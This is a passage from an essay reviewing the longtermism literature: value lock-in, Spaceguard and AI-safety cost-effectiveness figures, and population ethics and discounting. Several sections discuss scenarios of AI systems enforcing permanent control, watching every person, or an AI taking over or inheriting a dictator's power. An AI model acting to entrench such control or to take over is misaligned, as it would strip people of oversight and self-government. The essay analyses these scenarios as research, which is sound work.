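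Rebels are harder to deal with. Here Finnveden and colleagues assume that one institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Human rulers depend on soldiers and officials who can turn against them, but this institution would run on loyal AI. It could also assign an AI to watch every person. Finnveden and colleagues cite a 2022 rental price of about $10 an hour for eight high-end processors, which are probably enough to match a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost some $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. The scheme would be affordable only if computing became much cheaper or the world much richer, and Finnveden and colleagues expect both. They also doubt that such complete surveillance would be necessary, since it may be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling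 a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. They are most uncertain about hacking, because centralized systems may fail all at once.

Aliens are the exception, because they could be stronger than us when we meet them. According to the models the paper relies on, that meeting is probably billions of years away. Once the expansion of space has isolated a group of galaxies, an institution that still controls the whole group would face no further threat from outsiders.

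Finnveden and colleagues call the arguments about storage and disruption solid. They are less certain that AI systems could keep the same goals, because they know of no credible objection but cannot show that they have found every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments justify a probability of at least 20%.

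Those credences are about what is feasible, and the paper mostly doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to do it. Perhaps almost nobody would create an institution that they couldn't later change. Or perhaps most people would come to similar views about what is good if they thought for long enough. This second possibility is awkward for the longtermist, because if every civilization that reflects ends up with the same values, there are fewer persistent states to choose between, and our influence is limited to making sure that reflection happens.

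The methods also raise a moral problem. Resetting and testing a human mind in these ways would be gravely wrong. If the AI systems can suffer, an institution that treated them this way for a billion years might itself be a moral catastrophe.

### Karnofsky's weak point and Hanson's objection

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, relied on lock-in in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He later listed it among the series' weak points. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he asks why no emperor ever managed to keep a society permanently unchanged. He answers that rulers die and new generations replace old ones. Governments also can't see or control everything, droughts and shortages disrupt their plans, and many governments would rather improve things than preserve them. He thinks advanced technology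 could weaken all these causes of change. His extreme case is digital people living in a virtual world programmed to reset itself if anything important changes.

Karnofsky makes an exception for competition. A government with perfect control at home can still lose a war, and better technology would help its attackers too. Robin Hanson had raised this objection, and Karnofsky replies that competition might end anyway. Whoever automates research first could gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries within months. The great powers could agree to divide the galaxy, or settlements in space could be easier to defend than to attack. He is "far from confident" about any of this, and says that most of what he argued in the series holds even without lock-in.

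He also points out an asymmetry: a society that wants to stay open has to keep choosing openness, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in could settle its course indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues argue similarly that if there is some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, the world will eventually enter one. That is correct, but the world will also eventually leave that state if there is a fixed chance of leaving each year. The asymmetry is therefore only as strong as the case that p, the yearly chance of leaving, is very small.

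Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) disputes MacAskill's argument in *What We Owe the Future* that immortal AI systems could let a ruling ideology last as long as civilization does. Hanson argues that immortality would not be enough to keep values fixed. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values change, and programmers know that software "rots" even though it doesn't age. Immortality also need not produce a single ruler, since many immortals could compete with each other. He thinks lock-in would require one power to keep its values stable and also conquer everyone else. The only way he sees for that to happen is for an AI to race ahead of the whole world, which he finds implausible. Even then, he expects the winner to meet alien competitors in about a billion years.

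He seems right about immortality. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. But their argument rests on stored originals, resets and constant checking, which no firm or nation has ever had. The analogy with software is a bigger problem for their argument. A program file can stay identical for decades and still stop working because the systems around it have changed. Someone then has to update it, and each update could alter what it does. An institution must likewise choose between updating and decay, unless it can stop the world from changing.

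Aliens arriving in a billion years would be less of a problem for the longtermist. Finnveden and colleagues count values as locked in if they last for millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is. An order that lasted until the aliens arrived would easily qualify, although a billion years is far shorter than the trillions of years in the largest population estimates.

MacAskill wanted humanity to avoid premature lock-in through a "long reflection", a safe period of perhaps many centuries for working out what is good. Hanson also objects that any authority strong enough to enforce such a period, and to restrain competition during it, would be well placed to fix its own values forever.

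### Competition may be stable too

Competition can set a civilization's direction as well as make it unstable. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but the same land fed more of them, so they won the fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer or a farmer's subject without anyone deciding that this should happen.

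Competition could keep changing what people and machines value. But if technology eventually stops advancing, the most competitive way of life may stop changing too, and it could then dominate indefinitely. Hanson (2008) makes a similar assumption when he describes the edge of a colonization wave. He argues that to see a million years ahead, we have to assume that our descendants have already reached hard limits, and he pictures colonists hindered only by nature and each other. Such a future could be highly persistent, but it poses a problem for longtermists because it might be the same whatever we do now, unless we can prevent the competition itself.

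Assadi thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong agreements between many powers, or a large enough advantage for defenders that communities could ignore their rivals. If none of these exists, he finds it hard to see what else would. Suppose each has a 50% chance of working if the ones before it have failed. There is then a 12.5% chance that all three fail, and if competition is bound to win without them, an evolutionary future is at least that likely. These percentages are only an illustration, and Assadi doesn't advocate any particular estimate. Karnofsky draws a hopeful lesson from the same uncertainty. If this century decides whether we get a chosen order, endless competition or a deliberately open society, it matters enormously, even if no ruler ever locks anything in.

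Competition may also select only weakly among values, because AI systems may be equally good at gathering resources whatever they ultimately want them for. A colony that wants a galaxy of happy people has the same reason to seize stars quickly as a colony that only wants to spread, because it can make people happy later. This argument goes against Hanson's view that the fastest spreaders would come to outnumber everyone else. Which view is right depends on how many resources a colony must devote to its values during the race for resources, and how long that race lasts.

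### Values spread across light years

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so someone who sent a question from one side to the other would wait about 200,000 years for an answer. According to an essay in Nautilus, no government could keep order with such delays, just as police would be of little use if they arrived three weeks after a robbery.

Finnveden and colleagues reply that distant colonies don't need to communicate with each other. If every expedition starts with the same values and the same error correction, each can preserve those values on its own, and rules fixed in advance can settle any differences when two branches meet. A civilization that only wanted to outlive the Earth could also stay in a few neighbouring star systems, where messages take years rather than millennia.

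But on a galactic scale, the plan depends on an arrangement that the paper itself describes as riskier. For complicated goals, the paper recommends that one central source interpret the goals and all other systems try to act on its interpretation. It warns that if different parts of the institution each keep their own version, they are more likely to end up with slightly different values and come into conflict. Across a galaxy, the central source can't answer in time, so each colony has to interpret the goals for itself.

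Hanson's *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* describes the danger that a single colony could escape control, keep expanding and overrun the others. If settlers occupy 10¹¹ star systems for a billion years, that makes 10²⁰ system-years. For the expected number of escapes to stay below one, the yearly chance of escape in each system must be below one in 10²⁰. For a single order lasting as long, the yearly chance of failure only has to be below one in a billion.

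Settling the whole galaxy is compatible with lasting values if star systems are easy to defend, but probably not if an escaped colony can easily conquer its neighbours. With easy defence, the colony keeps only its own system. If each system had a one in ten billion chance of escaping each year, about 90% would then still be on the original course after a billion years. An escaping group would also have no unclaimed systems to settle if the first wave had already taken everything within reach.

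Hanson expects a future world government to notice the risk and perhaps to ban settlement beyond whatever distance it can manage. Such a ban would undermine the argument from galaxy-scale futures, which needs people both to spread out and to stay on course. A government that cared enough about keeping them on course might stop them from spreading out.

### Starting with ten years

The expected-lifetime formula assumes that p never changes. MacAskill argues that p could fall, because a government can use its time in power to extend its hold on power. For example, leaders who can secure their position for ten years could use those years to develop the means to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and believes a government may already be able to reach it, even though the technology for permanent lock-in doesn't exist yet.

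If each period is twice as long as the one before, 27 periods last more than a billion years in total. A government with a 10% chance of failure in every period has about a 6% chance of lasting that long. If its chance of failure starts at 10% and halves each period, it has about an 81% chance of never failing. MacAskill's idea works best if the rulers' risk of failure falls faster than their horizon grows. Still, 6% is a very large chance by the standards of the expected-value argument, and it would be bad if the rulers were cruel.

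He expects people in power to try. The history of purges, from the crusade against the Cathars to Stalin's Great Terror, suggests that rulers suppress rival beliefs when they can. Advanced AI could also make one country or coalition far stronger than the rest, and longer lives would give its leaders a selfish reason to stay in power. He later wrote more about this with Rose Hadshar in *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, January 2026).

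MacAskill doesn't think lock-in requires a single ruler. Countries could sign treaties that AI systems on both sides enforce. Parents who can choose their children's preferences, or companies that choose those of their AI systems, could unintentionally lock in the moral views of their time. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first, by arriving early or by winning an auction, could keep them forever. In that case, control would last by default, and how star systems are allocated would matter more than anyone's plan to rule them.

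*What We Owe the Future* had also given the idea a historical basis. It compared society to molten glass that can still take many shapes but may soon set, and described a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a review on the blog Crooked Timber, calls that pattern contentious, along with the claims that society is plastic now and that we can shape its future values. The 2025 essay depends much less on history. MacAskill accepts that civilization has been in constant flux, but compares it to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot. The comparison shows that past change is compatible with future stability. But a roulette wheel is built with slots, and the technological arguments have to establish whether history has anything equivalent.

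His own estimate is that about a third of the variance in the future's value, meaning the spread of possible outcomes, will disappear this century, mostly through something other than extinction or AI takeover. He therefore thinks that a good part of how well the future goes will be settled by 2100. The estimate is a personal judgement, and even if it is right, about two thirds of the variance will remain for later generations.

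## How a vast future turns into a claim about priorities

Even if the future could be vast and this century could decide much of its course, anyone who wants to improve it has to choose between bringing a good future about sooner, making it more likely, and making it better. Longtermists then have to show that the best of these options does more good than the best ways of helping people now, which requires numerical estimates of what money can achieve.

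### Safety before speed

By Bostrom's population figures, settling the Virgo Supercluster one second earlier would make room for about 10²⁹ more digital lives, or 10¹³ biological ones. Speed therefore looks enormously valuable, but by the same figures, never settling it would be much worse than settling it late.

Suppose a settled civilization produces v units of value a year, and the stars stay usable for T years. A delay of D years loses D × v. Raising the chance that settlement ever happens by Δ gains Δ × T × v. The loss and the gain are equal when

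D = Δ × T

The value v cancels out, so it makes no difference how many people live around each star. If T is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, D is 10 million years. Galaxies last longer than a billion years, so Bostrom writes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". With T still at a billion years, a ten-year delay is worth accepting for any cut in risk larger than one in 100 million.

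Treating the speed of development and the risk of extinction as independent is probably a mistake. Beckstead illustrates this with a rough calculation. He gives civilization a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion, so its expected duration is at least 10 billion years. Now suppose there is a 1% chance of war between nuclear powers this century, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war kills everyone. Together these give a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. If faster development got us through the dangerous period in 99 years instead of 100, that risk might fall by a hundredth, or 10⁻⁸. The reduction would add 100 expected years, a hundred times as much as the year gained directly.

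Beckstead is open to a similar calculation in which faster growth increases risk, and Greaves and Tarsney suggest how it might work. If the risk from AI depends on the values of the governments and companies that build AGI, and those values tend to improve, then faster growth could bring AGI before the values have improved enough. Bostrom's comparison is a good reason to care more about safety than about speed for its own sake, but it doesn't show whether going faster would make us safer.

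### From survival to trajectory

Beckstead agrees with Bostrom that reducing existential risk is worth far more than speeding up progress. With 10 billion expected years at stake, cutting the risk by one in a million is worth 10,000 years, while making the present century go twice as well would be worth only 100. He thinks humanity can achieve a cut of that size, because governments have already reduced their nuclear arsenals, tracked most large asteroids and set up disease surveillance.

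But he denies that the argument singles out existential risk. If p is the chance that humanity survives and V is the average value of the future if it does, the expected value of the future is p × V (counting extinction as zero). Preventing a catastrophe raises p. A lasting improvement in people's values might raise V instead, and increasing V by a millionth of its current value is worth as much as increasing p by a millionth of its current value.

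Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, finds a gap in Bostrom's step from the claim that humanity's long-term potential matters most to the claim that we should judge acts mainly by their effect on existential risk. The second claim follows only if reducing existential risk is the most effective way to protect or increase that potential. Extinction would be far worse than slightly worse social norms, but norms might be much easier to change, or fewer people might be working on them. Beckstead therefore replaces "reduce existential risk" with "change our development trajectory". He counts preventing extinction as an extreme trajectory change, although a later Effective Altruism Forum post, *Past and future trajectory changes*, reserves the term for improvements made in other ways.

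In an email reply that Beckstead published with his post, Bostrom pointed out that anyone can make a principle safer by weakening it until it amounts to "do what is best", which is true but useless. He also noted that getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe. The concept works well if most likely futures are either very good or very bad, and he thought many civilizations that were good enough might gradually approach the best possible course.

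Beckstead accepted that this was a key question. He argued that we can't conclude from the size of the future that reducing existential risk deserves priority over other trajectory changes unless we are highly confident that surviving civilizations converge on something close to the best outcome. He seems right, and the case for lock-in strengthens his point, because a civilization that can preserve almost any values for millions of years can also preserve mediocre ones.

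But his version is harder to act on. Researchers can list the main threats of extinction and study each one. Small trajectory changes are too numerous and unpredictable for that, and Beckstead observes that nobody could have foreseen the lasting influence of Jesus's life. He takes this as a reason to give more weight to broad efforts, such as improving education, science and political systems, because a plan shouldn't depend on predictions we are bad at making. Broad efforts still depend on guesses about how their benefits spread, though, and some of his have uncomfortable implications. He gave the suffering of animals on factory farms a lower priority than before because he expected that reducing it would do little to shape the far future. He also thought that saving a life in a poor country might have substantially smaller ripple effects than saving one in a rich country.

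### What $100 can do

Greaves and MacAskill compare ways of spending money. Their benchmark for helping people now is distributing insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions, which saves a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. They treat this as a rough upper limit on what $100 can do in the near future. More speculative projects might do better, and the benchmark excludes animals, but Greaves and MacAskill think even quite large increases in it would barely affect their argument. They also leave out the long-run effects of saving a life.

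For spending on extinction risk, the calculation is

lives per $100 = r × N

where r is how much $100 reduces the probability of extinction and N is the expected number of future lives. For N they use their main, low and restricted estimates (10²⁴, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴). To match bednets, $100 must cut the risk by at least 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ on the main estimate, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ on the restricted one.

The firmest numbers come from asteroid detection. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million and had found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and all those over 10 kilometres across in more than 99% of the sky. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact by one of these largest asteroids has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would reduce this chance by a twentieth, because people could deflect the asteroid or prepare bunkers and store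 food. They estimate that each $100 spent on the survey cut extinction risk by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

That money is already spent, so a donor today needs to know what further work would achieve. The remaining chance of such an impact in the next century is about one in 150 million, and finding the last large asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion. Each $100 would therefore achieve less than a thousandth as much as it did in the original survey.

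For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill use a 2017 paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose estimates of the chance of an extinction-level pandemic in the next century range from one in 600,000 to one in 50. They discard the method that gave the highest figure because it has known flaws, and take the geometric mean of the others, which is about one in 22,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimated that $250 billion spent on health systems would reduce the risk by at least a hundredth of itself. Dividing this by the cost gives

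(1/22,000 × 0.01) ÷ (2.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶

for each $100.

### The AI calculation

Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as human extinction or worse this century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Multiplying these figures gives a risk reduction of 0.001 percentage points, or 10⁻⁵. A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 reduces the risk by 10⁻¹².

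| Use of $100 | Cut in risk | Lives if N = 10²⁴ | Lives if N = 10¹⁸ | Lives if N = 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | not counted | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Spaceguard Survey (completed) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

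On the main and low estimates, every option in the table does more good than bednets. On the restricted estimate, further asteroid work does far less good than bednets. Pandemic work does slightly less, but would do more if the risk were a little above one in 16,000 instead of one in 22,000. AI safety still does 4,000 times as much good as bednets.

The longtermist argument needs only one such option. Even on the restricted estimate, if AI safety saves the equivalent of 100 lives per $100, any option 90% as good overall must save the equivalent of at least 90 for the same money. Helping people in the near future can provide only about 0.025 of those, so the rest must come from the far future. The AI estimate only has to be a lower limit, since finding a better way to help the far future would strengthen the conclusion.

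### Which numbers carry the result

The figures for AI are judgments. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. For the chance of catastrophe, they cite a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5%, but use a figure of 0.1%. They give no source for their assumption that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes. That assumption is harder to check because no one has observed a safety programme averting a catastrophe at a known cost.

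Greaves and MacAskill describe a combination of numbers that would defeat their argument. Suppose N is only 10¹⁴, the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001%, and spending $1 billion would achieve only a 0.001% relative reduction in that chance. Then each $100 cuts the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ and saves 0.001 lives in expectation, while $100 spent on bednets saves 25 times as many. They think it would be unreasonable to believe all three numbers together, but acknowledge that this is contentious.

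The argument still holds if any one of these numbers is as high as originally suggested. If we keep the small population but restore the 0.1% chance of catastrophe, $100 saves 0.1 lives. If we instead restore the assumption that $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes, $100 saves one life. If we keep both pessimistic AI numbers but expect 10²⁴ future lives, it saves 10 million. On the main estimate, then, the result depends mainly on the size of the future, and it holds under almost any assumption about AI as long as safety work helps on balance. On the restricted estimate, the result depends much more on the AI numbers. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, $1 billion must prevent at least 2.5 in every million catastrophes to match bednets. That is a very low threshold, but we can't confirm that a given programme meets it, or that it doesn't make matters worse.

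"The Case for Strong Longtermism" describes the AI safety field as it was around 2020, and the description is now out of date. It says that Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation focused on AI safety and policy, spent under $30 million a year on them, and that the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind were small. Growth since then matters because the first money in a neglected field usually goes to its best opportunities. Under one common model, in which total progress grows with the logarithm of spending, ten times as much spending makes the next dollar a tenth as useful. That would still leave 10 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate, so growth in the field alone is unlikely to reverse the comparison, whereas an error in the 1% assumption could be much larger than a factor of ten.

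Greaves and MacAskill argue that if no present project looks good enough, a government or foundation could fund research into which projects would work. That research would be worthwhile if later donors acted on what it found. To refute longtermism on the ground that we can't affect the far future, a critic would then have to show that no worthwhile option exists now and that none is likely to turn up. This fallback makes their position harder to refute, but it is a weaker claim than saying we already know of an option that beats bednets.

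### A few interventions or many

Greaves and Tarsney assume the comparison with bednets holds and ask what else would pass it. They find a fairly strong case for many ways of reducing technological risk, including indirect ones such as better forecasting or preventing war between great powers. Outside that category, the evidence soon gets thinner.

One exception is patient philanthropy, which means investing money so that future donors have more to give. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and two centuries later the Boston fund held almost $5 million. A government could seize such a fund, or its managers could waste it. Greaves and MacAskill think the returns would outweigh this danger, since even a 90% chance of misuse over a century amounts to only about 2% a year. Greaves and Tarsney think some additional saving would be worthwhile even if the future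 donors spent it on needy people of their own time.

Greaves and Tarsney are more doubtful about economic growth. If total well-being on Earth eventually reaches a ceiling, growth today only gets us there sooner. Settling space could raise the ceiling, so they count it as another plausible exception. They are very uncertain about trying to change humanity's moral values. A lasting change might matter enormously, but huge numbers of people have been trying in competing directions for thousands of years, and Greaves and Tarsney know of no clear mechanism to make an improvement permanent. Beckstead's broader goal may be right in principle, but for now the clearest ways to pursue it are mostly the ones Bostrom already recommended.

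### How many decisions

The bednet comparison assumes someone who can spend money on anything. Greaves and MacAskill extend it to small donors, who can give to the same organisations and should expect a roughly proportional share of the impact. Most choices, including everyday ones such as what to eat, offer a narrower range of options. A transport minister, for example, can't give the bus budget to AI researchers.

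Greaves and Tarsney consider an argument that the far future matters in these cases too. A nutritious breakfast might make you slightly more productive, which slightly raises economic growth, and the growth rate probably has some effect on humanity's long-run prospects. If 10³⁰ lives are at stake, even this tiny effect could matter more than whether you enjoy your breakfast. They call the argument suggestive but inconclusive, because nobody knows how much the effect weakens at each step. We also don't know whether faster growth is good or bad for the far future, so even if the argument succeeds, we can't use it to choose a breakfast.

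In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that the far future determines the best choice much less often than many longtermists suppose. He tests a demanding version of longtermism, which requires that the best option be near-best for the far future and that its expected long-term benefits exceed the short-term effects of every alternative. He is willing to grant that both conditions were met when the US Congress funded the Spaceguard Survey.

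His arithmetic for that case needs correcting. He supposes that an asteroid over a kilometre across hits Earth once in 6,000 centuries, that such an impact has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and that at least 10¹³ future lives are at stake. The survey's benefit would then be at most

10¹³ × (1/6,000) × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1,700 lives

for $70 million, or about $42,000 a life. Thorstad gives $7. At $42,000, the survey does worse than bednets, even if we assume that warning always prevents extinction. It does far better on larger population estimates, so even his model case for longtermism depends on how large a future we expect.

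Thorstad gives three reasons why such cases may be rare. Large long-term effects may be very unlikely, we may be unable to predict them, or we may not know which of our options would have them. He illustrates the first reason with an act whose long-term impact follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved. The chance of an impact above fifty lives is then less than one in a million, and the chance of anything astronomical is too small to affect the average. But he doesn't claim a bell curve always fits. If probabilities fall more slowly than impacts grow, the average can still be enormous. The right curve depends on how often ordinary acts have lasting effects, and Thorstad looks to historical research on persistence for evidence.

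Another version of *The scope of longtermism* applies Thorstad's view to a choice between two anti-malaria programmes. Greaves and MacAskill had suggested in 2019 that this choice should depend on the programmes' far-future effects. Thorstad thinks longtermism often fails within a single cause like this, even if it is true for a philanthropist who can fund anything.

### How much money

The amount that longtermism would have us spend is even less certain than the number of decisions it covers. Greaves and Tarsney illustrate this with a world that divides its output between present consumption and reducing existential risk, with logarithmic returns to both. It starts by spending 0.001% of output on risk. Let R be how many times more good an extra dollar does there than in the hands of someone living on $500 a year. In their example, the best share of world output to spend on risk works out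 as

R ÷ (R + 4,000)

The share is about 0.25% if the ratio R is 10 and about 71% if R is 10,000. Greaves and Tarsney report that some longtermists put R at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more, and they think the evidence allows for both.

In the AI calculation, R is about 4,000 even on the restricted estimate, if we use bednets as a stand-in for giving money to the very poor. The formula then implies that we should spend half of world output on reducing risk, or nearly all of it on the main estimate. So the standard argument may establish only a modest form of longtermism, but its numbers, taken literally, imply an extreme one. A longtermist who finds that absurd can argue that returns fall faster than the logarithmic model implies. This is plausible, since the model's defenders claim it only for a middle range of spending. Otherwise she has to conclude that the numbers are too high.

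Life in such a world would depend on where the money went. Greaves and Tarsney imagine one world in which most people work on asteroid defence, AI safety and counterterrorism, with just enough rice and beans to keep them going. In another, good opportunities for direct work on risk soon run out, and the best remaining way to make humanity safer is to have competent governments and a free, prosperous, well-educated public. They find the first, bleaker world somewhat less plausible because real people would burn out or rebel.

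## Whether unborn lives and distant times should count so much

In the figures for lives saved per $100, a person who never exists counts as a loss equal to a death, however distant the century. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known case for this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the 99% war and extinction was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old.

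With eight billion people alive, a war that kills 99% of them causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing everyone adds only 80 million more. Almost all the extra badness of extinction must therefore come from the loss of the survivors' descendants. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, that loss is more than 12,000 times the war's death toll. Rendall, who defends an impersonal theory of population ethics, cites an estimate that extinction would be about a million times worse.

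These ratios assume that the 80 million survivors rebuild. If they have only a 10% chance of doing so, the 99% war by itself destroys 90% of humanity's prospects, and the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war, even for someone who cares only about how many people live in the future. Others reject Parfit's ranking for moral reasons. According to a City Journal review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya thinks it natural to see the 99% event as almost as bad as extinction.

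### Why an empty future might be a loss

A total utilitarian agrees with Parfit because extinction prevents a vast amount of happiness. Parfit also expected support from people who think the mere sum of happiness has little value but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, because the highest achievements in all of these probably lie ahead. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes a related proposal that humanity's existence has a value of its own, beyond the welfare of future people.

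Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many moral views, not just total utilitarianism, lead to strong longtermism. But few of them tie value so directly to the number of lives. In Newberry's table, a settled Milky Way has 10²² times as many lives as Earth does, so if the lives are equally good, a total utilitarian must count it as 10²² times as valuable. It is much less clear that the galaxy's art would be 10²² times as valuable as Earth's.

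The total view faces a well-known objection, which Kitcher (2000), in *Parfit's Puzzle*, explains with a world of ten billion people whose lives are of very high quality. If only total well-being matters, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than that world. For example, ten billion people with 100 units of well-being each have a trillion units in total, while two trillion people with one unit each have two trillion. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. It is a practical worry for anyone planning to settle a galaxy, since the largest total might come from filling it with minds that need the fewest resources and have lives barely worth living.

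On a person-affecting view, extinction is terrible because everyone alive would die, as *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* emphasizes, but the absence of later generations is no further loss. The main problem for this view is the non-identity problem. In *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem*, McMahan discusses the billions of people who will suffer from droughts, floods and storms a century from now if industrial countries keep emitting carbon at the present rate. A different energy policy would change whom people meet and when they have children, so a century later almost entirely different people would exist. As long as the victims' lives are worth living, the cleaner policy would not have been better for them. The simplest person-affecting view then gives us no reason to stop polluting for their sake, which is very hard to believe.

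In a talk on the problem, Parfit defended his "No-Difference view", which holds that such effects are just as bad even if they are worse for no one. In *Reasons and Persons*, he was still looking for a "Theory X" that would solve the problem and also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He thought it better to hide the problem from officials deciding about nuclear energy, because they would probably choose more wisely if they falsely believed that a future accident would be against its victims' interests.

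A person-affecting theorist can accept the verdict about climate change and still deny that an empty future is a loss. Greaves and MacAskill describe "wide" versions of the view, which pair each person in the smaller population with someone in the larger one, regardless of identity, and compare how well off the two are. If both energy policies lead to ten billion people, the polluted world is worse because its people are worse off than their counterparts. If humanity goes extinct, there is nobody to pair, so these views don't count the empty future as a loss.

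Most of us think it is bad to create someone who will only suffer. But if extra miserable lives count against a future and extra happy lives count for nothing, a galaxy in which 99.9% of people are happy is worse than an empty one. A critic who wants to avoid both this result and the total view could give extra happy lives some weight, but less than the lives of people who already exist. Even then, AI safety could still do more good than bednets. On the restricted estimate it does 4,000 times as much, so it would stay ahead if each extra life counted for only a thousandth of a life saved.

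### Discounting the future

If we discount a benefit at a rate r for every year that we have to wait for it, a life t years away has a weight of

1 ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now counts for about 1/21,000 as much as a life today. A life today counts for about 10⁴³ times as much as one 10,000 years from now, and that factor is larger than the number of biological lives in Newberry's Milky Way scenario. If population and well-being stayed at today's level forever, the entire future would count for as much as about 100 years at that level without discounting.

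Greaves and MacAskill concede that a modest positive discount rate defeats their argument. This is nearly right, but it depends on how soon people expand into space. Suppose the rate is 1% a year. If people filled the Solar System within 1,000 years, at Newberry's 10¹⁹ lives per century, the discounted total would be about 5 × 10¹⁴ lives, which is more than the restricted estimate. If they took 2,000 years, it would be about 20 billion. A longtermist can therefore accept a 1% rate only if she expects very rapid settlement, and even then she must give almost no weight to the billions of years that made the argument distinctive.

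Parfit argues against discounting on the grounds that a date has no moral importance in itself. He says that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years, which he finds outrageous. The correct figure is just under 300 million deaths (a billion would take about 425 years), but this hardly makes the result less outrageous.

He examines six arguments for a positive discount rate and gives much the same answer to all of them. Each rests on something that matters and often goes with distance in time, and we should discount for that rather than for time itself. For example, radiation that escapes in 400 years may kill fewer people because someone will have found a cure, but each death would matter just as much. Later generations may be richer, so that an extra dollar helps them less, but some of them may be poorer. Money we receive early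 can earn interest, but if we destroy a beautiful valley to build an airport, nobody can reinvest the enjoyment we would have had from it. A majority that cares little about the future may be entitled to get its way, but that doesn't make its view right.

The most serious of these arguments is that, without a discount rate, a tiny benefit that lasts forever could require us to give up almost anything. Parfit replies that we should instead limit what any generation must give up. A discount rate is a poor substitute, since it may favor preventing a minor catastrophe soon over a major one later, even if both would require the same sacrifice to prevent. He seems right, but his solution still helps the critic, because it also limits what longtermists can demand.

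Almost all moral philosophers favour a zero rate, but economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill describe the zero-rate view as reasonably widespread, citing a survey of academic experts on social discounting in which a minority, 38%, agreed with it.

### Partiality towards people alive now

Most of us think parents may favour their own children and governments their own citizens. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that some plausible accounts of partiality would also let us favour people alive today over people in the far future, but they doubt this would give people today enough extra weight to defeat longtermism.

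Parfit considers a discount for kinship, under which our grandchildren count for somewhat less than our children. He thinks it has to level off above zero, because we owe something even to strangers. A yearly discount eventually shrinks the value of any fixed number of lives to almost nothing, but if each life's weight never falls below a thousandth, 10³⁶ lives still count as at least 10³³.

Partiality also gives little support to donating to bednets. A donor in Boston probably has no personal tie to a child in a malarial region, so the critic must hold that being alive at the same time is a special relationship. Perhaps it is, since contemporaries can trade, cooperate and complain to each other. But the relationship would have to be very strong to justify counting the child's life as thousands of times more important than a future person's.

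Parfit adds that we may not favour our own people when we inflict serious harm. If the US government expected its nuclear tests to kill several people, it would have no right to move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that foreigners died instead. By the same reasoning, partiality towards people alive today is a weaker excuse for a company that builds a dangerous AI system than for a donor who buys bednets, because the company imposes a risk on future people while the donor only declines to help them.

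*On the Prospects of Longtermism* argues that longtermist values are unlikely to become locked in while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them. This could be true whether or not such partiality is justified.

### Does AI takeover avoid the problem?

Besides AI takeover, Greaves and MacAskill consider an authoritarian leader who gets superintelligence first, uses an AI army and police force to crush all opposition, and then hands power to an AI that shares his ideology. They think both cases avoid most of these disputes about unborn people, since a large population would exist either way and the futures differ in how well people live. Total utilitarians and wide person-affecting theorists both care about that. On a "narrow" person-affecting view, two futures with different people in them are not comparable, but Greaves and MacAskill find the view implausible for this reason.

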